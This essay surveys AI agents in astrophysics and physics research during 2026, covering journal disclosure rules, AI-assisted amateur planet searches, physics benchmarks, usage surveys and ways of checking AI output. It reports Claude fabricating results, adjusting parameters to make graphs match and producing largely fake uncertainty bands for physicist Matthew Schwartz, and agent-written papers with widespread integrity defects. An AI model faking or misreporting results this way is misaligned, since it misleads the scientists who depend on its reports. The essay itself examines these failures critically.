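Rao's best example of the new way of working is a paper on the star system Cygnus X-3, which Nicholas White wrote without co-authors. Rao takes it as proof that AI can replace the students and postdocs who usually help with such work. But White acknowledged AI only for editing and formatting, so the example shows an experienced astronomer working alone and gives little evidence of what AI can replace.

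He would replace paper counts with open ratings, in which AI rates each paper and readers publicly endorse or dispute the rating. This is hard to reconcile with his second assumption, because a system that can't do astrophysics is a poor judge of papers better than any it could write. Human readers would have to do the difficult rating, and journals already struggle to find reviewers. Journal submissions have also surged, which suggests that many authors have so far used easier writing to produce more papers rather than deeper ones.

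### Where Kipping stands

Kipping is closer to the lead professor's position than Hogg, Peiris or Rao are. He uses AI for code, debugging, literature searches and proofreading, and would reportedly be unlikely to take on a student who refused to use AI on principle. If his reason is that such a student couldn't compete for jobs, he accepts the professor's argument as a prediction, though he dislikes its implications.

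His attitude to students is hard to reconcile with Hogg's view of academic freedom. If students should be free to use whatever tools they like, they should also be free to refuse one. A supervisor can fairly turn down a student whose methods don't suit the group, but if most supervisors turned down students who refuse AI, those students would have to give up on a career in astronomy.

Kipping differs from the professor mainly in his unease about where AI is leading, but he still tried Claude Code after the meeting. He also hopes that cheap AI will let people outside universities do science.

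### Planet hunters without a degree

Pavel Rabtsevich, a 28-year-old product manager in Spain, tested that hope in Kipping's own field in September 2026. Wright (2026) reports in *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?* that Rabtsevich had no formal training in astronomy and no telescope. He asked Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and another AI tool to look for regular dips in brightness in public measurements of more than 126,000 stars from NASA's TESS satellite.

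He settled on a star about 116 light-years away that dims every 3.18 days, consistent with a planet 1.4 times as wide as the Earth passing in front of it. The same dips appeared in data from 2018 and 2020. He then used Claude Code to run 74 tests that might have proved him wrong. He says the search and the tests took about two weeks, and that he chose the tests and judged the results himself.

MIT, whose astronomers operate the TESS satellite, approved Rabtsevich's request to have it measure the star every two minutes from 31 October to 26 November. He published in advance the times when the star should dim and promised to report it if the predictions failed. Dips at those times would strengthen his case, but two stars that regularly eclipse each other could also cause them.

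Two other outsiders, both independent researchers, each report a planet candidate. Tripp, in Salt Lake City, wrote *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate in the Nearby M-Dwarf Binary* (2026), and Vora, in Bengaluru, wrote *A 36.34-day Sub-Neptune Candidate Transiting the Nearby K Dwarf TIC 402710280* (2026). Their papers are better evidence of what outsiders can do with public data than of what AI adds. *Infinity Machine* (2026) tests AI more directly, with a research agent that also searched TESS data.

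| Search | What it covered | Candidate's width (Earth = 1) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabtsevich | 126,000 stars | 1.4 | Could be a pair of eclipsing stars |
| Tripp | 38,746 signals that TESS software had already flagged | 0.7 | Could orbit either of two neighbouring stars |
| Vora | 10.3 million light curves | 3.75 | No sharp image yet to rule out a hidden companion star |
| *Infinity Machine* | About 17,000 stars | 1.6 | Could be eclipsing stars or a faint neighbour |

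None of these candidates is a confirmed planet. Outsiders can also contribute in other ways. Vora found that the times in one set of TESS light curves were off by about two minutes at the dips in question, and reported the error to the team that produces the light curves.

The *Infinity Machine* search cost only about $58, or a third of a cent per star. However, the person running it had to check the results by hand, and found eclipsing stars and other false signals that the agent's own referee program had let through. The agent then needed a stricter referee. Someone who couldn't recognize these false signals might have announced several of them as planets.

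Confirming exoplanets was a bigger bottleneck than finding candidates. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that confirmation is hard because there are so many candidates and astronomers must compete for so few telescopes. He doubted that AI tools would necessarily help with that. Wright writes that a NASA model has identified about 7,000 exoplanets in TESS data. Most of these must be candidates, since astronomers have catalogued only about 6,400 planets by any method.

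It has also become harder for outsiders to get a planet candidate confirmed. ExoFOP is the website where astronomers coordinate follow-up observations. Since 19 August 2026, according to Tripp, it has accepted candidates from the community only after a peer-reviewed journal has published them. A surge of AI-assisted candidates may have prompted the change, but the rule applies however someone found the signal. Many researchers post their papers on arXiv before journal publication, and arXiv requires newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Tripp and Vora both got their papers onto arXiv, so these barriers don't keep everyone out.

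Planet hunting is also an unusually good subject for amateurs because the data are free, the method is well known, and later observations can disprove a prediction. Simulating the formation of a galaxy would require a supercomputer in addition to a $20 subscription. Kipping's hope therefore looks justified for work on public archives, but amateurs still depend on professionals to check their findings.

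### The rules of 2026

Journals and archives have mostly chosen disclosure over either of Hogg's extremes, but they disagree about what authors must disclose. The European journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* (A&A 2026) doesn't require authors to disclose AI use for improving their language and coding or searching for information, as long as a human oversees it. They must disclose any other use of generative AI. This policy is close to Peiris's relaxed view of coding, but it requires less openness than she asks for. It also leaves unclear whether an agent that writes an entire program is "improving" the author's coding.

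The American Astronomical Society (AAS), which publishes several of the field's main journals, takes a position closer to Hogg's. It posted its *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* (2026) on 9 September, and its publications committee wrote in a letter that every new submission would need a statement on AI use from later in the autumn. The guidelines cover the text, code and figures that authors prepare for a manuscript, but not AI's general use in research, so an astronomer who asked Claude which question to study might not have to declare it.

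*Listening to the Standard Candles* (2026), a search for artificial signals in pulsating stars, includes a disclosure written with these guidelines in mind. Its author used three LLMs to draft text, derive and check results, and write the analysis programs. The author then checked every reference by hand and took full responsibility for the paper. Under Hogg's colleague rule, the LLMs gave far too much help for something that isn't a co-author. Peiris would probably accept this use of LLMs if the author could defend every step.

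The American Physical Society goes further towards adoption. According to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*, authors may use AI for data analysis and even scientific reasoning, which Natalie Hogg wants to reserve for people. They must name the tool and its version and describe the instructions they gave it. Of these journals' requirements, this is the closest to David Hogg's full record of every exchange.

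arXiv has the harshest penalty. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked LLM output risk a year's suspension, if there is "incontrovertible evidence" such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, a peer-reviewed outlet must accept their papers before arXiv will. It sounds like ban-and-punish, but arXiv punishes authors for failing to check their work and not for using AI, which fits Peiris's demand that they take responsibility for it.

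Hogg's worry about policing still applies. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but warned that arXiv might not be able to enforce it at scale. An author who deletes the leftover note and checks that the references exist can still submit an analysis that nobody has read carefully.

AAS's *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* require reviewers to read the whole paper themselves and make a recommendation they can justify, and remind them that the manuscript is confidential. A referee who connected his inbox to an agent, as the lead professor did, would need to consider whether this gave the agent access to confidential manuscripts.

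On the blog telescoper, the managing editor of the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* reports a large increase in submissions involving AI, from nonsense to perfectly reasonable uses. The journal allows AI but requires authors to declare it. Students may also use it if they declare it and explain how they tested what it produced, though the editor remarks that by then they might as well have written the code themselves.

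## How much of a scientist's work can AI agents do?

The lead professor gave his 90% estimate in January 2026 without measuring anything. Over the rest of the year, researchers tested agents on unpublished physics problems, asked hundreds of scientists how much time AI saved them, and sorted hundreds of thousands of scientists' requests to AI by task. No study covers a scientist's whole job. Agents are far better at some parts of it, such as calculation, than at others, such as deciding what to calculate.

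### A physics paper in two weeks

The best evidence of what an agent could do when the professor spoke comes from Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who caught Claude faking results. In December 2025, he set out to write a theoretical physics paper with Claude Opus 4.5, guiding it as he would a second-year graduate student. *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) reports that Schwartz finished in two weeks. He estimated that the paper would have taken him about four months without AI, and a graduate student up to two years.

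Schwartz had first asked several leading models to complete the task, and all of them failed. Claude then repeatedly invented results, skipped steps and left out its own earlier work. He did his own calculations alongside and kept them from Claude so that he could compare the answers. He spent more than 50 hours on supervision, reviewed 110 drafts and exchanged over 51,000 messages. That is about 17 messages for every minute of supervision, so he can't have read most of them closely.

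These numbers allow a rough test of the 90% claim. Four months of full-time work is about 700 hours. Schwartz's 50 hours would be 7% of that, leaving 93% for Claude. But professors also teach and sit on committees. If Schwartz had spent a third of his working time on the project, it would have taken about 230 hours, and Claude's share would be 78%. Both figures overstate Claude's share, because Schwartz spent more than 50 hours, and that total may not include his own calculations. They also depend on his guess about how long the paper would have taken without Claude. Sokol reports that Schwartz put the normal time at a year.

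This was only one paper, but it suggests that when the professor spoke, an agent could do most of the labour on a theory paper for someone who could have written it without the agent. Schwartz guessed in the spring that LLMs might rival postdocs within another year, and at calculation they did so sooner.

### Calculation

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (February 2025) introduced 57 new problems in cosmology and high-energy theory, ranging from undergraduate to research level. Models at the time failed most of the research-level problems.

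Scores on some other physics benchmarks stayed low well into 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked why physicists who used the models thought so much better of them despite the low scores. They had experts, mostly at Yale, check six benchmarks for the source of the errors.

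Many of the answers marked wrong were correct. One problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no marks. Other questions had a mistake in the key or left out necessary information. With the flawed questions repaired or removed, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on CritPt.

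The new score covers only 54 of CritPt's 70 challenges, partly because the team lacked the time and expertise to check the rest. On four of the other benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that the model had failed every time, so they would have missed any wrong answers that had been marked correct. Still, the old scores clearly made AI look much worse at physics than it was.

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, built a cleaner test. Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Raju began in the spring by giving a model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. He and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked other physicists for similar problems and collected 50.

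The problems had to be unpublished because an LLM may have read any published solution during training, and could then repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Turning off web search doesn't solve this. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Raju's benchmark, found that agents did almost as well without the web, even on problems that needed detailed formulas from the literature. It concluded that the models had memorised large parts of that literature.

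Some contributors sent results from their private notes. More often, contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it until the published answer no longer helped. Raju, for instance, had co-written a paper on black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. His benchmark problem is to find the "Page time", roughly when information starts to come back out of a black hole, in a similar four-dimensional setting.

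To solve it, an agent has to find the earlier paper and rework its equations for four dimensions. The new equations have no exact solution, so the agent must write a program to solve them numerically, taking care near the end points, where they are hard to handle numerically. The adaptation took one of the earlier paper's authors about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several. The result is a number nobody could guess, which makes it easy to grade.

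In September 2026, Raju told a colloquium that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time he had the full set, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, seemed to have solved nearly 90%. The team showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra answered that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked their solutions, found subtle errors and corrected them, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50.

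| Agent's model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

The scores depend heavily on the choice of model. On Raju's black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that an expert would have noticed. Every agent failed the only problem that Astra missed, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution relies on a play on the problem's wording.

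Each agent had only one run, and a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate as low as 89%. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their own problems, so the answers may not have been completely new to the models. Only six of the 50 problems concern gravitation or cosmology, the areas closest to the lead professor's. These limitations don't change the main result much. The best agents now cost less than a lunch and are about as accurate as a leading physicist on calculations that the physicist can finish in a day.

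Physicists' own accounts support this, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. A Turkish physicist reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, when the original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. But Claude may have been trained on his thesis, or on papers based on it, which is what Raju was trying to avoid. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the benchmark's faulty solutions, now uses a free subscription from OpenAI to have Astra check one of his old papers a day. Its checks have produced comments on nearly all of them.

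Cecilia Garraffo's test at the Center for Astrophysics went much worse. By the spring of 2026, she had asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of spacetime around a rotating black hole in one alternative to Einstein's theory of gravity. Both "failed miserably", she told Sokol. Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that turned out to restate existing ideas in a complicated way. Astra might do better, but Garraffo was also asking for a solution that nobody had found, whereas Raju's contributors knew their problems had solutions because they had already solved them.

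### What a well-posed problem leaves out

A well-posed problem contains all the information needed to reach one definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists get to such a problem only after they have a theory of some part of the world, then a good question to ask of it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation.

An astronomer might notice that real dwarf galaxies contain fewer stars than her simulation predicts. Exploding stars may have blown the gas out, the simulation may be too coarse, or telescopes may be missing the faintest stars. She has to decide which explanation to test first, and what calculation would test it, before she has a problem that Raju could have put in his benchmark.

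*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 was trying to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field. There were far too many electrons for any computer to calculate their behaviour directly, so Laughlin guessed a formula for all of them together that had the right symmetry. The guess was correct and won him a Nobel Prize. A modern agent could quickly work out the consequences of Laughlin's formula, but the hard part was thinking of it. Sous helped to run the audit that raised AI's physics scores, so he has no obvious reason to play them down.

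### Code and data analysis

Most astronomers spend more time on data than on black hole equations. ReplicationBench, a project led by Christine Ye, then a third-year undergraduate at Stanford, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published astrophysics paper. According to Ciucă's July 2026 slides, *Cosmic Co-Discovery with AI*, the agent receives the paper's text and data and must recover its main numerical results. The paper's authors write the tasks, and a program grades the answers. People also rate how well the agent understood the task and check whether it cheated.

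The tasks vary widely in how long they take. It takes minutes to cut a catalogue of 1.7 billion stars down to the 864,268 that are nearby and have precise distances and measured velocities. Working out the mass of a black hole takes hours, and building a program that calculates gravitational forces takes months.

This is apparently the test Trotta cited, with a best score below 20%. The newest models in the slides' chart, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about Astra. Technical execution errors made up 45% of the failures, procedural errors 35% and lack of persistence 20%. In one case, the agent wrote new functions that were too simple, despite explicit instructions to reuse a method from earlier tasks.

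Small error rates also compound over long projects. If an analysis has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get the whole analysis right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. An agent can therefore look excellent on single problems and still fail at most long projects. A modest gain in reliability can then make it useful for both. Alyssa Goodman's success with her map of a galaxy involved a single step, since she already had the data and knew which motion she wanted to isolate.

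Most of the recent evidence on coding comes from scientists' own estimates. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage, reports that OpenAI surveyed 251 of the scientists in its ChatGPT study, who estimated that coding for research would take nearly three times as long without AI. At Harvard in April, a panel of scientists who use agents heavily described research going up to ten times faster. The professor's tenfold claim therefore matches what some enthusiasts describe, but it is well above the average estimate from the surveyed scientists, who were already keen on AI.

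These estimates cover only speed, and scientists rarely measure the quality of their code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey that asked researchers to describe one coding task they had done with AI. Most tasks involved handling data, making graphs, debugging, scientific computing or statistics. In over half of the accounts, researchers mentioned running the code to check it, but few mentioned automated tests or a second person's review.

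### Reading, writing and everything else scientists ask for

Two days before the closed meeting, Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) described an OpenAI report on how scientists and engineers used ChatGPT. Most used it for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculation. The lead professor included mathematics and analytical reasoning in his 90%, which went well beyond how most of them used ChatGPT.

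By the autumn, the scientists in the study by Liao and colleagues still used ChatGPT mostly to work with text. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages and writing 27%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). OpenAI researchers ran the study, and the participants had signed up for free access. To protect their privacy, the team classified the messages automatically without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the categories by hand.

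Scientists who use Claude ask for different things. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, and a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the shares for August and September. Data analysis made up 34% of sessions in the Claude chatbot and 48% in Claude Code, while writing made up 32% in the chatbot. Anthropic was also studying its own customers, and the difference suggests that scientists choose a tool to suit the job, so neither company's figures show how they use AI overall.

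Message counts like these are also a poor measure of how much work AI does. A scientist may send twenty messages to polish one paragraph, then one that starts a night of computing. Reading and writing therefore probably make up a smaller share of the scientific work AI does than of the messages scientists send it.

Anthropic compared use with capability more directly by having an LLM judge how well AI could in theory do each research task. Researchers used Claude for the fifth of tasks rated highest two to four times as much as the time they spend on those tasks would suggest. They hardly used it for the lowest fifth, which includes most physical work. A chemist who spends half her week at the bench could not hand 90% of her work to a program without a robot. The professor's claim is far more plausible for a theoretical astrophysicist like him, who does no lab work, than for scientists in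 general.

OpenAI's survey respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. In the earlier table of speed-ups, that corresponds to AI taking over 60% of the hours, the bottom of the professor's range, if checking uses up a fifth of the time saved. About 45% of respondents said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value to them. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates altogether, arguing that people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse.

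Google's *AI in Science*, a study from September 2026, found a much smaller effect. More than 600 scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 45-hour week. The two surveys may partly measure different things, since a scientist can do her research tasks twice as fast and still spend most of her week in meetings and classrooms. Many of Google's respondents also used AI less, as only about half used some form of it every day.

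The number of papers has also risen, but by far less than tenfold. About 30% more high-energy theory papers were posted to arXiv in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, according to 虎嗅's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). Papers appear some time after the work is done, and the strongest models only arrived in the autumn, so 2027 may be different.

### Choosing questions and experiments

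Liao and colleagues found that 68% of their participants had sent ChatGPT at least three messages to develop research ideas. But only about 23% of those messages asked it to come up with a research question. In 35%, scientists asked for help with a specific question of their own, and in 36% they wanted to refine an idea they already had. Chris Liao says it is still unknown how many of AI's ideas end up in published papers.

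Anthropic surveyed 528 researchers, who rated generating ideas and collecting data as the most important uses of AI but rarely used Claude for either. Perhaps they tried it and disliked its ideas, or they enjoy coming up with their own.

Chandra and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their experience, agents that have to propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. Agents also tend to keep working on a problem that is too hard, when a good researcher would look for an easier one that is just as interesting. The team admits that it hasn't measured any of this and that other physicists may have had better results.

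Jaffe and Sherburn measured something close to this in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. The best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the best model at the time of the Princeton meeting was about a third as efficient as the best human attempts.

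This is the strongest evidence that agents are learning to choose well, and it is relevant to astrophysicists who simulate galaxies, because they have limited supercomputer time and must decide which simulations to run. But Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks came with a goal, and an agent that finds the most efficient way to answer a question may still be unable to judge whether the question was worth asking.

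*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents more freedom and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, gave an agent each paper's central question, and had that paper's authors grade the agent's work. They titled their summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They argue that in real research, people often can't tell whether an approach is working, so they have to backtrack and try something unconventional.

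Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an answer that differs from the one they spent months on. The result is still compatible with TasteVal, because an agent that is good at picking the next experiment can fail to notice, after thirty of them, that the project has gone in the wrong direction. Sous describes the same weakness in physics, where models drift, forget what they have already established and struggle to find the next meaningful step.

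Two of the best-known theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study use AI in a way that fits this pattern. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses OpenAI's models for some calculations and for searching the literature, but didn't mention asking them what to work on. He also said that many physicists now find AI helpful with calculations that used to be too long.

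### Interpretation

Nobody has a good benchmark for interpretation, because a benchmark needs an answer key. The closest thing to a measurement may be the argument over Raju's answers, in which Astra's result conflicted with an expert's and Astra explained which was wrong and why. But Astra only had to find an error in a calculation. When two measurements conflict, as in Natalie Hogg's example of the Hubble parameter, both may be right and the theory may be incomplete.

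An astronomer would probably need new data to find out whether a theory is right. A theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature, says Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, in a *New York Times* article translated into Russian as Чанг (2026), *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*. This limits human theorists just as much, so it doesn't count against the professor's claim about his own work. But faster theoretical work won't speed up physics by the same amount, because telescopes and particle colliders won't get faster with it. Google's respondents already reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

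As of late November, AI had made no discovery in physics that physicists recognised as major, according to Huxiu (虎嗅). The largest result was a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atoms. Reviewers accepted the proof, but it confirmed what physicists already assumed. One researcher claims to have worked out a new approach to quantum gravity with Astra, but nobody yet knows how to test it.

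### How much of the 90% claim holds up?

By December 2026, the evidence strongly supported the professor's claim for calculation. Agents could also do a large part of the coding, data analysis, reading and writing in many projects, and some of the work of choosing experiments. If he meant that AI could do something useful in about 90% of the kinds of work he does, he was probably right, and may already have been right in January.

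If he meant 90% of his hours, only Schwartz's project comes close, and only on generous assumptions. The surveys suggest savings of between a sixth and a half, but they average over many scientists, including some who teach a lot or use AI only lightly. A theorist who spends most of his week calculating and programming and has learned to work with agents could save much more.

The 90% claim is weakest for deciding which problems matter and what the answers mean. These tasks may take up only a tenth of a senior scientist's time, so the figure could be roughly right as a share of hours and still exclude most of what the Institute hired the scientist to do.

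## Can the results be checked?

The case for full adoption and Trotta's case for restraint both depend on how well people can check an agent's work. How hard that is depends mostly on what the agent has produced.

### From integrals to interpretations

Results are easiest to check in mathematics. Kipping could test his integral with a few numbers, without relying on ChatGPT's explanation. For long proofs, mathematicians can use proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to 虎嗅, a machine checked all of the roughly 17 million lines of code in the proof. Nobody has to read those lines, but people do have to confirm that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis.

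Programmers test code by running it on cases where they already know the answer. These tests matter most when a program gives a wrong result without any error message. Huang (2026), in *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists*, gives the example of a program that should match objects in two catalogues if they lie within 2 arcminutes of each other. The programmer has typed the limit in arcseconds, which are sixty times smaller, so the program searches an area 3,600 times too small and misses nearly all the matches. A test with two objects one arcminute apart would expose the mistake. But if an agent writes both the program and the test, it may use the wrong unit in both, so it is safer for the scientist to choose the test case.

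Astronomers don't know in advance which signals in real data are genuine, so they test a search by adding artificial ones. For example, an astronomer looking for planets can add artificial dips to the brightness measurements of 1,000 stars and run the agent's search on them. If the search finds the dips in 700, it probably also misses about 30% of real planets with similar dips. Running the search on scrambled data, which have no regular dips, shows how often it raises a false alarm. The astronomer should hide the locations of the artificial dips from the agent, which could otherwise adjust the search until it finds them.

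Physicists have taken the same precaution with themselves. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO collaboration, which looks for gravitational waves, secretly faked a signal in its detectors. Their colleagues found it and had a paper ready by the time they learned, in March 2011, that the signal was fake.

Planted signals can show that a search works, but not whether a real dip in brightness comes from a planet or a pair of eclipsing stars. An astronomer has to interpret the dip to decide that, and the tests so far help little with this step.

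The physicist Steve Hsu based a paper in *Physics Letters B* on an idea from GPT-5 for finding out which changes to quantum mechanics would violate relativity. In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim accepted that the paper's mathematics was technically correct, but argued that the resulting criteria had "nothing to do with the actual problem". He added that other physicists had answered the question decades ago.

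Oppenheim also praised Hsu's work on systems for deciding when to trust an LLM's output, so Hsu was not a naive user. The journal had also accepted the paper. Hsu may well disagree with the criticism, and no calculation can settle who is right. A reader commenting on the blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* complained instead that Hsu explained the AI's role in a separate paper rather than the main one. A referee who knew where the idea came from might have looked harder at whether it was relevant.

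### Checking the work behind a paper

A finished paper doesn't show the failed runs that an agent left out or the numbers it changed. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes how the university, working with US national laboratories, assessed 135 papers that nine AI agents had produced. The researchers found integrity defects in 114, or 84%. Only three of the agents produced even one paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set.

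Matthew Schwartz ran into the same problem at Harvard. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, he recounts how Claude adjusted parameters to make graphs match instead of looking for the actual error. He kept asking it to recheck its work until it reported no more problems. It then made a graph with convincing uncertainty bands, which turned out to be largely fake. The graph would have looked the same in print as a genuine one, and Schwartz needed his expertise to catch it.

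Sometimes the expertise needed to check results comes from the audience. *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Paul Sutter, a cosmologist and science communicator, presented work he had done with AI-written code at a conference. A colleague pointed out that some of it was hallucinated. The problem was caught only because someone there knew enough to object, and by then Sutter had shown the results to many of his colleagues.

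### Setting models against each other

The lead professor checked results by taking a problem from Cursor to Claude and then to GPT. This takes minutes, but it is less useful if the models make the same mistakes.

If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as a mistake in a textbook they were all trained on, that cause alone makes all three wrong in 5% of cases, fifty times as often. Adding more models with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 5%.

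The professor would mainly want to know how far to trust an answer that all three models give. The table is based on the assumption that when two or more models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Share of each model's errors with a shared cause | All three models wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.8% |
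| All | 10% | 10% |

When the models share half their errors, agreement between them only reduces the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to about 6%. Disagreement is more useful because it means at least one model is wrong and shows the professor where to look.

Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are now old, and they were answering test questions, not doing research.

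Raju's benchmark offers newer evidence. All five agents failed the problem with the play on words. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all five failing any problem would have been less than 1%. Gemini and GLM, which come from different companies, also made the same mistake on the black hole problem, so a physicist who checked one against the other might have found that they agreed.

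Huang's experiment shows that the value of checking also depends on the model that does it. He had a small open model, Qwen, play 144 astrophysicists working on 2,592 everyday tasks, with and without simulated AI help. In the strictest version, it had to rederive equations, check arithmetic and units, and inspect code line by line. No style of AI help consistently beat working alone. When another small model, DeepSeek, played the astrophysicists, strict checking was the best way to use the help. Qwen graded the work in both runs, so in the first run it may have approved its own mistakes. Both models are also far weaker than those the professor used.

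If he shows GPT an answer from Claude, GPT may follow the same reasoning and miss the flaw. He could reduce this risk with little extra work by giving each model only the question, comparing the answers, and working through any disagreement himself. When the models agree, he still needs a test that doesn't depend on an LLM, such as a numerical check or a limiting case with a known answer.

### The 872 "major errors"

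Agents can also check people's work. In November 2026, Casey Handmer, an entrepreneur with a doctorate in physics, announced on X that his project had used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for errors in published astrophysics. He said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors in well-cited work, most of them still uncorrected. The project's website gave the number of major errors as 872.

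Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, replied on 19 November with *In defense of astrophysics* (2026). He found that the audit of 50,269 papers was mostly shallow. For most papers, the project had looked only for signs such as leftover chatbot text, copied passages, retractions and forgotten "TODO" notes, and had found very little wrong. It had checked only 659 papers closely, starting with the 200 most cited and adding 459 later, and all 872 "major errors" came from these.

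That makes 1.3 major errors per paper, in a group that includes some of the best-known work in the field. Either astrophysicists have overlooked serious mistakes in many of their most important papers, or Claude was labeling things as major errors that astrophysicists would not.

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few claims about papers he knew. The first claim concerned a 2015 paper in which Ma, Hopkins and colleagues compared simulated galaxies with real ones. Heavier galaxies tend to contain a larger share of elements such as oxygen, and the team reported that the simulations matched how this relation had changed over time.

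Astronomers estimate the share from a galaxy's light, using conversion formulas called calibrations, which can give different answers for the same galaxy. Claude objected that the match relied on mixing calibrations for galaxies at different distances. Torrey thought that calling it a match was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and so not an error. Claude's proposed correction was barely readable and used a single calibration of a kind that the field generally avoids relying on. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that criticise the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

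Claude seems to have found a real point of debate and labelled it a mistake. To tell the two apart, Torrey had to know how much astronomers trust each calibration and how close a match they expect from a simulation. That judgment is again a matter of interpretation, even in a quantitative paper.

Durrett also discusses the fourth error on the list, in a 2018 paper on simulating exploding stars. Claude claimed that, contrary to the paper's claim, the method doesn't conserve momentum exactly, because it applies a correction separately to each neighbouring patch of gas. This is easier to test, since the explosion's pushes in different directions should cancel out when seen from the star, and someone with the code could add them up to check.

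Durrett says that "a lot" of the 872 errors are Claude's own, but he doesn't give a rate. Torrey looked at only a few, in papers he knew rather than a random sample. No reply or correction from Handmer was known by early December, so the share of accusations that are false remains unknown.

Experts could estimate it by judging a random 50 of the 872. At two hours each, that would take 100 hours, while checking the whole list would take more than 1,700, or most of a working year. Durrett supports using AI to correct the literature, but he points out that in this project people spent their time on the AI's errors.

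### Mistakes that AI does find

Other checks have gone much better. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. One was a paper he co-wrote in 2023. He had long doubted a calculation in its last section, and ChatGPT found that the proof of one theorem there was wrong. He writes that mathematicians often know about such mistakes but rarely correct them in public.

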